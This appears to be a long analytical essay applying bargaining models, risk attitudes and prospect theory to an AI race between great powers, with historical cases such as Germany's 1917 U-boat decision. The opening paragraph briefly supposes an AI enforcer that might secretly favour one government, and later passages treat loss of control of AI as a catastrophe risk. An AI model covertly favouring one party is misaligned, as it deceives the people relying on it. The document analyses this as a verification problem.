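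An AI system could enforce the lottery's result only if both governments were sure that it would follow its instructions and did not secretly favour one of them. Nobody can yet verify this reliably for the most capable systems. A system strong enough to overcome a great power's resistance would also be close to what the two sides were competing for, so giving it control might mean surrendering the prize.

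Timing is another obstacle. The governments need to hold the draw while the outcome is still open, but a system able to enforce it may not exist until one of them is well ahead. If the leader's chance of winning had risen from 60 to 90 per cent by then, and it would give up at most 10 percentage points to avoid a fight, it would refuse any draw that gave it less than an 80 per cent chance. A less capable system could be ready sooner if its only task were to operate locks on chips that both countries had already placed in joint custody. The loser would then have to seize the chips by force, which is harder than refusing to hand them over.

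## What winner-take-all stakes change

People who call the race to advanced AI winner-take-all may mean that the prize is enormous, that only one contestant will win, or that a partial share of the prize is worth little. These claims often appear together, but they affect the bargaining range differently. An enormous prize narrows the range, having a single winner does not change it by itself, and the range can disappear if partial shares are worth little.

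### A very large prize

The bargaining model measures the damage from fighting as a share of the prize's value, so a larger prize makes that share smaller. Suppose each side is equally likely to win and fighting would do each of them damage worth 10. If the prize grows from 100 to 1,000, each side's damage falls from 0.1 to 0.01 of the prize, and two risk-neutral states can then agree only on divisions that give each between 49 and 51 per cent.

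The range keeps its absolute size, because 2 per cent of 1,000 equals 20 per cent of 100. Two states that know the odds and trust each other would still settle. But a range that is narrow relative to the stakes leaves little room for error. When costs are 0.1, mutual optimism rules out a deal only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning average more than 60 per cent. When costs are 0.01, an average above 51 per cent is enough.

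The advantage of attacking first works in the same way. Fearon shows that no division is safe from attack if striking first, rather than being struck first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. The increase must exceed 20 percentage points when each side's cost is 0.1, but only 2 points when it is 0.01. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ever been large enough to cause a war on their own, even in July 1914, but his doubt is less reassuring if a 2-point advantage would be enough.

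A larger prize also makes attitudes to risk more important:

| Value of the prize, if fighting costs each side 10 | Range for risk-averse states (exponent 1/2) | Range for risk-neutral states | Exponent above which the range is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16–84% | 40–60% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 24–76% | 49–51% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 25–75% | 49.9–50.1% | 1.003 |

A state with an exponent of 1.03 likes gambling slightly, and is indifferent between getting half of the prize for certain and a 49 per cent chance of getting all of it. An equally slight dislike of gambling, with an exponent of 0.97, would double the width of the range. A government's past behaviour may not reveal which attitude it has because, as O'Neill notes, the same person can be risk-averse about small gambles and risk-seeking about large ones, or the reverse.

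These figures assume that the damage stays the same as the prize grows. Powell (2006) suggests it may be more natural to assume that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If a fight would destroy a fifth of it, two evenly matched risk-neutral states can agree on any division that gives each between 40 and 60 per cent, however large the prize is.

Some of the damage from a fight over AI would be of this kind, such as the destruction of data centres and chip factories. Losing control of AI would be too, because it would deprive the winner of the prize. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe leaves no prize for anyone, each side in an even race has a 42.5 per cent chance of winning. The risk alone is then a loss of 0.075 to each side, and the range would be empty only with an exponent above about 1.23. If two governments believed the 15 per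 cent estimate and expected a settlement to remove the danger, there would therefore be deals that both preferred to racing, even over an almost limitless prize.

### A contest with one winner

In the basic model, every war already has a single winner, who can impose its favourite outcome. Assuming that the AI race will have only one winner therefore adds nothing to the model. The assumption matters only when the race is compared with a less decisive contest.

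Suppose the winner of an even contest would get 80 per cent of the prize and the loser 20 per cent. Risk-neutral states would still expect half of the prize before costs, so their bargaining range is the same as when the winner takes everything. Two risk-seeking states with exponents of 2 and costs of 0.1 can now settle on an equal split, as they could if most wars ended in a draw. Risk-averse states have less room to settle. If their exponents are 1/2 and they face the same costs, the value of fighting rises from 0.4 to 0.57, and the range narrows from 16–84 per cent to 33–67 per cent.

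All-or-nothing outcomes thus make fighting less attractive to cautious states. Fearon similarly argues that weapons and doctrines that increase the chance of total victory or total defeat can widen the bargaining range, because states that care most about survival have more to fear from war.

Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. They scale this advantage from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything. Governments in their model can only race or pause, and cannot divide the prize. A government that pauses while its rival races is more likely to lose, so pausing is more dangerous when the loser gets nothing. A settlement in the bargaining model avoids this problem because it binds both sides. If neither government trusts the other to stop, the model from Roussel and colleagues is the better guide,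 and winner-take-all stakes do make restraint harder.

### When a partial share is worth little

A government might value a 40 per cent share of the AI future much less than a 40 per cent chance of all of it, for either of two reasons. It may want control over everyone else, which no partial share can provide. This is a case of convex utility. Or it may be content with a share but expect to lose it, which is a commitment problem. The two can look the same to an outside observer.

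Suppose A and B are risk-neutral and evenly matched in a fight over a prize worth 1. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and B offers A half of the prize to avoid it. A expects B to grow strong enough to take everything back after a tenth of the period that A cares about. The offer is therefore worth only 0.05 to A, while fighting has an expected value of 0.4, so A fights. An observer who assumed that A would keep its half would have to conclude that A was risk-seeking, with a utility exponent above 1.32.

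If someone could guarantee that the division would last, A would accept any share above 40 per cent, while a government that wanted total control might still refuse half. Inspections and locks on chips could therefore satisfy a government that fears losing its share, but would do little for one that wants everything. A government with either motive could say that AI will have only one winner.

A's fear also depends on an expected shift in power. If both states expected a settlement to collapse eventually into another even contest, settling would only postpone the fight, and each could enjoy half the prize in the meantime.

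Fearon argues that disputes over strategic territory can look indivisible for this reason. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The islands mattered little in themselves, but the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

But concessions that strengthen a rival do not always lead to war. Powell describes a later analysis by Fearon in which one state demands territory a little at a time, and each gain makes it slightly stronger. The other state is just willing to accept each demand, so the two never fight. War becomes possible when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in the rival's power. Powell calculates that if fighting destroys a fraction d of the benefits, the rival's chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. That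 is 25 percentage points if fighting would destroy a fifth of the benefits, but only about 2 points if it would destroy a fiftieth.

Computing power could change hands a few thousand chips at a time. But if AI that can rapidly improve itself requires a minimum amount of computing power, the shipment that took a country past that minimum would have the same effect as the loss of the pass. Whether a government can safely concede part of its computing power depends on whether such thresholds exist and whether both sides know where they are.

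### Whether a share would last

Economic growth might erode a partial share even if nobody broke the agreement. The research organisation Forethought examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can invest its output in making more workers, so a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

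Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 per cent of their combined output and exchange neither goods nor technology. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, the smaller one's share has fallen from 40 to 14 per cent. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has 2 per cent, although its own output has nearly tripled.

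Forethought concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The objection it takes most seriously is that countries behind the frontier can copy the leader's discoveries. Another objection is that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a leader with less than half of world output could not outgrow all the others together. The United States now has about a quarter, but Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent.

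Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. A commenter on the version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* posted to the forum LessWrong thinks it would become easier to keep advances from spreading once AI systems do the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This argument holds only for a leader that has already automated its research and can secure its systems against theft and hacking. Until then, the ease of copying gives a country with a partial share some protection.

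Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system would have far more energy than all its rivals. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take over 90 per cent of these resources. But even if countries claimed them in proportion to their output, whichever was ahead at the time would keep its advantage. A settlement that divided only today's computing power would not rule out a permanent lead. The smaller partner would have more reason to accept a settlement that also fixed shares of future resources, or kept technology flowing between the two sides, provided it could be enforced.

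### What 40 per cent means

It is also unclear what 40 per cent of the AI future would be. O'Neill argues that the usual definition of risk attitude, based on the curvature of a utility function, has no meaning unless the goal has an *interval scale*, on which equal differences represent equal amounts. Money has such a scale because adding a dollar to $2 is the same operation as adding a dollar to $5, but there is no clear sense in which the step from an IQ score of 60 to 70 equals the step from 130 to 140. Most foreign policy decisions involve several goals with no common scale. O'Neill accepts Fearon's use of territory but asks what the result means for disputes where no such measure exists. Fearon grants that the meaning of risk aversion depends on what the states are bargaining over.

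Even when outcomes can be measured on a scale, whether someone counts as risk-seeking can depend on which scale is used. O'Neill imagines someone who invests $10,000 for ten years at an interest rate i, with a utility of i^(3/2). This investor is risk-seeking about interest rates, preferring an even chance of 6 or 14 per cent to a certain 10 per cent. But the investor is risk-averse about money, because they would exchange the same gamble, which pays $27,490 on average, for a certain $27,000.

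The same reversal could occur with AI. Suppose a country's income from AI is proportional to the cube of its share of computing power, so that half the computing power brings an eighth of the income, and its utility is the square root of its income. Having 40 per cent of the computing power is then worth as much to it as a 25 per cent chance of having all the computing power, but having 40 per cent of the income is worth as much as a 63 per cent chance of having all the income. The same preferences therefore make its government risk-seeking about computing power and risk-averse about income.

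Countries can make an agreement more acceptable by changing what they divide, but not by describing the same agreement differently. If two such countries face an even contest with costs of 0.1, splitting the chips equally is worth 0.35 to each, less than the 0.4 from fighting. Pooling the chips and splitting the income equally is worth 0.71 to each. Used separately, the two halves would produce between them only a quarter of the income that they produce when pooled. The countries therefore prefer fighting to splitting the chips because the split wastes income, not because they like risk. However, the pooled system would need joint control, and each side would have to trust that the other could not seize it.

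O'Neill offers two definitions of risk attitude that do not need an interval scale. One compares decision-makers with each other. If a treaty is worth as much to Washington as a 40 per cent chance of victory, and as much to Beijing as a 60 per cent chance, Washington is more risk-seeking than Beijing. The comparison does not show whether either government is risk-seeking in absolute terms.

The other definition uses goals that come in separate parts. O'Neill asks the reader to choose between two gambles. The first is a coin flip between getting both a sports car and a speedboat and getting neither. The second is a coin flip between getting only the car and getting only the boat. Both gambles give a 50% chance of each item, so it doesn't matter which item the person likes better. Someone who prefers the first gamble is risk-seeking by this definition. For AI, the two items might be economic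 leadership and military superiority. A government that thought each nearly worthless without the other would prefer the all-or-nothing gamble.

O'Neill acknowledges a weakness in this test. Everyone would prefer an even chance of a pair of shoes or nothing to the certainty of a single shoe, and that preference doesn't reveal anything about their character. Chips and the electricity to run them are also of little use separately, so the test works better for broad goals than for the ingredients of AI.

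O'Neill's criticism undermines the label "risk-seeking" more than it undermines the bargaining result, because a government can compare an agreement with a gamble between victory and defeat without deciding what fraction of the AI future the agreement would give it. In the even contest with costs of 0.1, for example, an analyst could ask officials whether they would prefer a specific draft treaty to a 40 per cent chance of victory.

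### Why abundance could favour settlement

If AI makes everyone much richer, a larger share of the wealth may be worth less to governments, leaving them little reason to gamble for it. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, made this argument in a 2018 talk and developed it in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024). He assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount.

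Suppose two countries each hold half of today's resources. If the total grows by 50 per cent, keeping half raises a country's utility by 0.41, while taking 90 per cent raises it by 0.99. The larger share more than doubles the gain, so each country still has a strong incentive to grab it. If the total grows a thousandfold, keeping half raises utility by 6.9 and taking 90 per cent raises it by 7.5, only about 9 per cent more.

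In the bargaining model, such preferences leave a very wide range of divisions that both countries would accept over fighting. Suppose the loser of a fight keeps what it has today and the winner takes the rest of the expanded total. An even chance of winning is then worth about as much as a certain 2 per cent of that total, so even if fighting cost nothing, the two countries could agree on any division between about 2 and 98 per cent. The thousandfold growth makes winning everything about 11 times as valuable as it would be today, which reduces a fighting cost of 0.1 to about 0.01 relative to the value of winning. A cost that small would nearly close the range for risk-neutral states, but here the diminishing value of extra resources keeps it open.

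Logarithmic utility does not fully support Drexler's conclusion that the larger share would matter less. Going from a 50 to a 90 per cent share adds 0.59 to utility at any level of wealth, which looks small only beside the rest of the gain. Drexler recognises this, and points out that most people with $100,000 a year would be far more motivated to double it than to get $200 million instead of $100 million. This intuition is plausible for personal consumption, and it implies that the value of extra wealth falls even faster than it does under logarithmic utility.

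It is less plausible for power. Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". He also maintains that countries with unequal resources can all be secure, but does not argue for this in the essay. In the growth example above, the country whose share fell from 40 to 2 per cent was nearly three times as rich as before, but its rival's economy was about fifty times the size of its own. A government that cared only about living standards might accept that, but one that feared domination would not unless it had a defence that did not depend on the size of its economy. Rendall and colleagues also think scarcity might largely disappear as a source of conflict, but they contrast this hope with Jens Jørund Tyssedal's argument that AI cannot end scarcity.

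Most governments presumably want both income and power. Suppose the benefit from income is proportional to the square root of a government's share of the prize, and the benefit from power to the cube of that share. Half the prize then brings 71 per cent of the full benefit from income but only 12.5 per cent of the full benefit from power. In an even contest that costs each side 10 per cent of the value of winning, two such governments would accept an equal split as long as power made up less than about 53 per cent of that value. If a larger prize reduced the costs to 1 per cent of the value of winning, the limit would fall to about 37 per cent.

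## Leaders who profit from a gamble that is bad for their country

A leader with no taste for gambling can still act like a risk-seeker if staying in office depends on the result. If a modest settlement would lead to removal and only victory would prevent it, a long shot becomes attractive.

Suppose the leader of state A will stay in power only if A gets at least 0.6 of the prize. Its rival, B, offers 0.5, and A would have a 30 per cent chance of winning the whole prize in a fight. A leader who accepts the offer is certain to lose power, so one who cares only about staying in power will fight for the 30 per cent chance of keeping it. But if A's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of the prize, the country can expect only 0.2 from the fight, less than half of what B is offering.

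The leader need not be entirely selfish to choose to fight. If the leader puts weight w on staying in office and 1 − w on the country's payoff, settling is worth 0.5(1 − w) and fighting is worth 0.3w + 0.2(1 − w). The leader therefore fights whenever w is above one half.

B may be unable to prevent this by offering more. If a fight would cost B 0.25, it will concede at most 0.55. Any division that gives A between 0.2 and 0.55 would leave both countries better off than fighting, but none would save A's leader, who needs 0.6. B would prefer conceding 0.6 to fighting only if fighting cost it more than 0.3.

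The same leader can also be extremely cautious. If 0.4 were enough to stay in power, accepting the offer of 0.5 would keep the leader in office, and the leader would refuse to fight even with a 95 per cent chance of winning. Experiments on politicians' personal taste for risk would not detect this kind of risk-seeking, because it comes from the leader's situation.

### Goemans and Fey's model

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, call such attitudes "institutionally-induced" risk preferences. In their model, each leader depends on a *selectorate*, the group of people whose support decides who holds office, and stays in power with the backing of a majority. The larger the country's share of the prize, the more likely each member is to support the leader. If s is that probability and the selectorate has n members, Goemans and Fey approximate the leader's chance of staying in office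 by

Φ[√n(s − 1/2)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A closer approximation would have 2√n in place of √n, which makes the curve steeper but leaves its shape alone.

With 200 members and the closer approximation, raising each member's probability of support from 45 to 55 per cent lifts the leader's chance of survival from about 8 to about 92 per cent. Raising it further to 65 per cent adds only about 8 more points. This S-shaped curve is convex where the leader expects to fall and concave where the leader expects to survive, so leaders are risk-seeking about bad outcomes and risk-averse about good ones. Prospect theory makes a similar prediction, but bases it on how people feel about losses relative to a reference point. Goemans and Fey also use the S-shape to answer Fearon, whose doubts about risk-seeking leaders concern people who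 like risk over the whole range of outcomes.

Leaders in the model can choose how much risk to take. For example, a general can strip troops from one part of the front to break through at another, or a government can try an untested weapon. Goemans and Fey allow any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged and ask which is best for the leader. For a leader who expects to lose office, the best gamble ends in either total defeat or a result just good enough to stay in power.

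In the first example, leaving costs aside, an all-or-nothing war gives A an average of 0.3 and saves its leader 30 per cent of the time. A strategy that gives an even chance of 0.6 or nothing has the same average but saves the leader 50 per cent of the time. Total victory would help the leader no more than 0.6 does, and it is less likely.

### Bargaining between two leaders

In the model, B's leader then either makes an offer or gambles. If B's leader makes an offer, A's leader can accept it, or reject it and gamble. Either leader can add risk, but neither can remove risk the other has created. Both know the expected result of the war and what the other needs to survive.

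B's leader needs half the prize to have an even chance of keeping office. A's leader needs 1/(2α) of it, where a lower α means A's selectorate is harder to satisfy. With large selectorates, the S-curves become almost vertical at these points, which makes Goemans and Fey's main theorem simple to interpret. If α is above 1, the two requirements add up to less than the whole prize, so some division keeps both leaders in office. If α is below 1, no division does.

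Suppose A is losing and can expect only 0.2 of the prize from the war. If α is 1.25, A's leader needs 0.4 to stay in power. B's leader can concede that much and stay safe with the remaining 0.6, so the two settle, and A gets twice what it could expect from fighting. If α is 0.75, A's leader needs about 0.67, and B's leader would lose power by conceding it, so B's leader makes an offer that A's leader will reject and lets A gamble. A's best gamble yields 0.67 or nothing and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, which leaves B's leader with about a 70 per cent chance of staying in power.

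If B is losing instead, its leader gambles even when some division would save both leaders. This result seems to depend on the rule that only B can make offers, since A's leader cannot propose the division. Goemans and Fey expect their main findings to hold if the sides take turns making offers, though this one probably would not.

The model leaves out the costs of war, but moderate costs would not change the choice of a leader who clearly prefers the gamble. It also does not rely on private information or on distrust between the two states. The commitment problem is within A, whose selectorate would gain by promising to keep a leader who accepts poor terms but would have no reason to honour the promise once the terms are known.

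### Paying a leader to settle

In the first example, settling leaves the country 0.3 better off than fighting. The country could use part of this gain to compensate the leader for losing office. Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* similarly argues that conflicts of interest within a country lead to war only if moving gains between groups is costly. Otherwise a government would choose whichever outcome leaves the most to share, even if the group that profits from war is a thousand times more influential than the group that suffers.

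Davis models a government that gives weight k to the group that gains from war and weight 1 to the group that gains from peace. When it transfers some of the gains from peace to the pro-war group, only a fraction θ arrives. With Davis's logarithmic utilities, the government values a settlement as if its size were multiplied by θ^(k/(1 + k)). If half of every transfer is lost and k is 3, a settlement counts for 59 per cent of its value. If nothing is lost, θ is 1 and k has no effect. Losses can also favour peace, because a government has less reason to go to war if much of the gain would be lost in sharing it out.

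Davis's objection is weaker when the leader's own survival is at stake. A leader who steps down in return for a pension or immunity from prosecution has to trust successors to keep the bargain. In the example, if defeat would leave the leader with nothing, settling is attractive when retirement is worth more than 30 per cent of the value of staying in power. A retirement that might end in prison probably would not be worth that much. The formal model in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* likewise implies that leaders concede more when the result matters less to their tenure and when losing office has milder consequences.

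### Germany's decision of January 1917

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's choice between a negotiated peace and unrestricted submarine warfare, in which U-boats would sink merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. On 12 December 1916 Germany proposed peace talks without naming any terms. The introduction to *The German "Peace Offer" (December 5, 1916)*, on the website German History in Documents and Images, calls the offer ambiguous and arrogant, and says its failure made the U-boat decision easier. A week later the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", terms that British leaders knew Germany would refuse. On 9 January 1917 Germany's leaders decided to begin the campaign on 1 February. On 2 April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war on Germany.

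According to Goemans and Fey, Germany's leaders needed more from the war than Britain's did. The German elite refused to share power with the working class and hoped to reward workers with conquered land and foreign payments instead. Many in the elite feared that a peace without such gains would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could offer political reform, and in 1918 they more than doubled the electorate. Germany was also losing. General Ludendorff, who led the army with Field Marshal Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war went on.

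The U-boats might force Britain to negotiate, but they would probably also bring the United States into the war. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. The military leaders accepted the danger, and on 8 January Hindenburg summed up their meeting by saying "We count upon war with America".

Other evidence suggests overconfidence. The chief of the naval staff called success guaranteed in a memorandum that German History in Documents and Images reproduces as *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare (December 22, 1916)*. He expected the U-boats to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and make Britain sue for peace within five months. *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* also describes the navy's case as a promise of victory by slide-rule calculation. Leaders who believed this could have chosen unrestricted submarine warfare without being risk-seeking.

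Goemans and Fey reply that the commanders were less certain than they sounded. When Bethmann Hollweg asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the navy asked in return where Germany would be in the autumn if it had not used its U-boats. Ludendorff said he expected only to make Britain ready for a "sensible peace", not to bring it to its knees.

These remarks cast doubt on the navy's promise, but they do not show that the campaign was a poor bet. If Germany was going to lose anyway, a risk-neutral government might have tried it too. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign made the result more uncertain without improving it on average. The warnings they quote from Bethmann Hollweg and the interior secretary, Karl Helfferich, show mainly that failure would be worse than an ordinary defeat.

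It is also doubtful that Germany could have had a compromise peace. Admiral Scheer wrote, in an account reproduced by War Times Journal, that the rejection of the December peace proposals convinced the Germans that their enemies would not accept any. Goemans and Fey argue that there was no commitment problem, because Germany was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions even though this would have made a future attack harder to resist. But their argument covers only Germany's fears. Lloyd George's demand for guarantees, including an end to Prussian militarism, suggests that Britain did not trust Germany to keep a settlement.

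Bethmann Hollweg's position illustrates a simpler mechanism, in which a leader must agree to a gamble to keep his post, whether or not the gamble succeeds. In December a Reichstag deputy, Hans Peter Hanssen, wrote in his diary that the chancellor's days were numbered unless he gave in on the U-boats. He agreed, but lost office anyway in July 1917. *Erich Ludendorff vs. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg (July 1917)*, from German History in Documents and Images, recounts how Ludendorff helped to force him out.

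### Gambling for resurrection

Goemans and Fey suggest that the Verdun offensive of 1916, the U-boat campaign and the offensives of 1918 were increasingly risky attempts to rescue the German regime. Political scientists call this *gambling for resurrection*. In Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), citizens know less than their leader about whether a war is wise, so they have to judge the leader by the result. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue it even when a well-informed public would stop. In Goemans and Fey's model, the leader gambles even though everyone is well informed, so better information would not always solve the problem.

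Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, show why the incentive affects only leaders in trouble. A dispute makes a leader's future standing less predictable. A leader whose expected standing is one standard deviation below what is needed to survive has a 16 per cent chance of staying in office. A dispute that doubles the standard deviation without changing the average raises this chance to 31 per cent. For a leader equally far above that threshold, the same dispute lowers the chance from 84 to 69 per cent. Since leaders survive most months, Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect disputes to endanger the typical leader.

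The strongest statistical support comes from civil wars. In *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, Prorok (2015) compared leaders who were responsible for a war with those who were not. She counted leaders as responsible if they were in power when the war began or had political or family ties to the leader who was. Her replication data cover government and rebel leaders in all civil conflicts under way between 1980 and 2011. Responsible leaders were between 65 and 96 per cent more likely to be punished for doing badly, through loss of power, exile, prison or death. Their wars were about four times as likely to end in major victory or total defeat, and they were 69 per cent less likely to make concessions.

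This pattern fits gambling for resurrection, but it may also arise because leaders who choose war are more stubborn or care more about the issue than leaders who inherit a war. Prorok recommends that mediators address the personal safety of leaders responsible for the war along with the political dispute. She also points out that Colombia's peace process with the FARC rebels began in 2012, shortly after leaders who were not responsible for the war had taken over.

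Evidence on wars between states is less direct. Using data on 178 countries from 1840 to 2014, Valenzuela Correa and Smith find that autocrats become more likely to start disputes the longer they rule, while democratic leaders become slightly less likely to. Their explanation is that an established autocrat is secure enough to survive a defeat, as Saddam Hussein did after invading Kuwait. Their model predicts that leaders at high risk of removal are also especially likely to start disputes, but they do not test this. *Ambiguity causes conflict* accepts that leaders can be more risk-seeking than the organisations they lead, but attributes most wars to disagreement about the balance of power.

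The studies also disagree about which governments have most to fear from failure. *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* finds that the result of a conflict has relatively little effect on how long democratic leaders stay in office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith expect the result to matter more to democratic leaders than to long-established autocrats. It is therefore hard to tell from regime type alone whether Washington or Beijing would be more tempted to gamble.

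### Whether the mechanism fits AI policy

The tests concern wars and military disputes, and none shows that anyone's job depends on being first in AI. A president who had promised to win the race might find a treaty as damaging as losing. An official or the head of an AI company could face the same incentive if whoever appointed them would replace anyone who came second. Kedziora and Stone's *Rulers and Generals* (2009) offers a partial parallel, in which rulers use battles to judge their generals' competence. A company head could not sign a treaty between states, but could lobby against one.

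Losing an AI race may be less likely to remove a leader from office than losing a war. Voters can see that an army has surrendered, but they would find it harder to tell which country has the better AI, so a leader who was behind could still claim to be ahead. The leader may also leave office before the race ends.

A risk of catastrophe could restrain even a selfish leader. Suppose racing gives the leader in the first example a 30 per cent chance of keeping office, but also carries the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues assume. The leader should then settle if, compared with losing office, a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as staying in power would be good. Leaders who expected to die in the catastrophe would probably consider it that bad, but those who dismissed the risk would still race.

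Governments can also change what a leader needs to stay in office. The shares in a settlement must add up to the whole prize, but both leaders can persuade their supporters that they did well. If an AI agreement gave each leader a visible success, such as new medicines or investment at home, both could stay in office after accepting a division that neither could otherwise have defended.

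## Prospect theory: fighting to avoid a loss

A government may also prefer a gamble because it sees the settlement as a loss. *Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that they take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Goemans and Fey's leaders also gamble when they face a bad outcome, but only because it would cost them their jobs, whereas in prospect theory the dislike of losing is enough. If Washington and Beijing each hoped to control advanced AI alone, each might see an equal split as a loss and prefer to race, even knowing the odds.

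### How people value gains and losses

People measure gains and losses from a starting point called the *reference point*. It is often what the person already has, but it can also be what they expected or hoped for. An employee who expected a bonus of $1,000 and receives $600 may feel that they have lost $400.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe people's preferences with two formulas. The *value function* gives the value of a change z from the reference point:

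v(z) = z^α if z is a gain, and

v(z) = −λ(−z)^β if z is a loss.

The exponents α and β are normally below 1, so each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Losing $200 is less than twice as bad as losing $100, so a person may prefer a 50% chance of losing $200 to a certain loss of $100. The same curvature makes people cautious about gains, because winning $200 is less than twice as good as winning $100. λ measures *loss aversion*. If it is 2, losing a sum feels twice as bad as winning it feels good.

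The other formula describes *probability weighting*. Instead of multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability p, people multiply it by a weight:

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ).

If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If δ is somewhat below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles and guaranteed sums of money. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. The median δ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With a δ of 0.69, people treat a 5 per cent chance of a loss like an 11 per cent chance, a 50 per cent chance like 45 per cent and a 95 per cent chance like 85 per cent.

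On these estimates, a certain loss of $100 is as bad as a 64 per cent chance of losing $200. Curvature alone would make it as bad as a 54 per cent chance, and probability weighting accounts for the rest. When the chance of loss is small, people instead avoid risk, because they give that chance too much weight and will pay extra to avoid the loss.

### From personal choices to war

In a 1996 article on loss aversion and framing, the political scientist Jack Levy examined what prospect theory implies for bargaining between states. He summarised the main implications in 1997 in *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*. The theory predicts that leaders will take more risks to keep their country's position than to improve it, and that after a defeat they will take excessive risks to recover what they lost. It also predicts that states will find it easier to cooperate in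 sharing gains than in sharing losses.

Levy points out that loss aversion favours peace only when the reference point is the status quo. Each side is then reluctant to fight and risk what it already has. People are biased towards their reference point, wherever it lies, so a state whose reference point is better than its current position will be unusually willing to take risks to reach it.

*Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004) applies the theory to threats to explain why it should be easier to deter a rival from acting than to compel it to act. A state that obeys a demand to stay out of a territory gives up a possible gain, but one that obeys a demand to withdraw gives up something it already has.

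In *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining* (2007), Butler added the value function and probability weighting to Fearon's model of war. He compared four kinds of reference point from which a state might measure gains and losses: a share that reflects its power, an equitable share, some version of the status quo, and what he calls an "I-want-it-all" position. Each state's willingness to accept an offer depends on its own reference point, and whether the two sides reach a deal depends on how their reference points combine. Butler showed that bargaining can fail even when both sides have complete information.

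### When each side thinks it deserves everything

The consequences are clearest in the most extreme of these cases, where each side believes it is owed the whole prize. Maresca (2025) begins with this case in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* and suggests that it describes parts of each side in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

If A gets a share x, it counts the remaining 1 − x as a loss, so the settlement is worth −λ(1 − x)^β to A and, by the same reasoning, −λx^β to B. Any division is therefore a loss to at least one side, and to both if each gets some share.

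If they fight, A wins everything with probability p and then loses nothing. With probability 1 − p it loses the whole prize, which is worth −λ. Fighting is therefore worth −λw(1 − p) − cA to A. Setting this equal to the value of a settlement gives the least that A will accept:

xA = 1 − [w(1 − p) + cA/λ]^(1/β).

B loses everything with probability p, so the most it will concede is

xB = [w(p) + cB/λ]^(1/β).

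No settlement is possible if xA is greater than xB. If β, λ and δ are all 1, the formulas reduce to p − cA and p + cB, the two ends of Fearon's bargaining range.

In an even contest that costs each side 0.1, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses imply that each side gives its 50 per cent chance of defeat a weight of 0.454. Dividing the cost by 2.25 gives 0.044, and adding this to the weight gives 0.498. Raising that total to the power 1/0.88 gives 0.453. B will therefore concede about 0.45 of the prize, but A demands about 0.55, so they fight.

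Each of the three features of prospect theory narrows the range in this contest, but none of them closes it alone at the estimated values:

| Features included | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| None (risk-neutral states) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Loss aversion only | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Curvature only | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Probability weighting only | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Curvature and weighting | 0.49 | 0.51 |
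| All three | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With costs of 0.1, stronger curvature (β below about 0.74) or stronger weighting (δ below about 0.57) could close the range alone. Maresca illustrates the first case with a β of 0.45 and the second with a δ of 0.4. Loss aversion alone can never close the range, because it makes the prize feel λ times as large without changing the cost of the fight. The range then runs from p − cA/λ to p + cB/λ, which always leaves some room.

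Probability weighting can close the range even if β is 1 and neither side has convex utility. This is because two sides that each treat a 50 per cent chance of defeat as 45 per cent behave much like mutually optimistic states, although both would state the odds correctly if asked.

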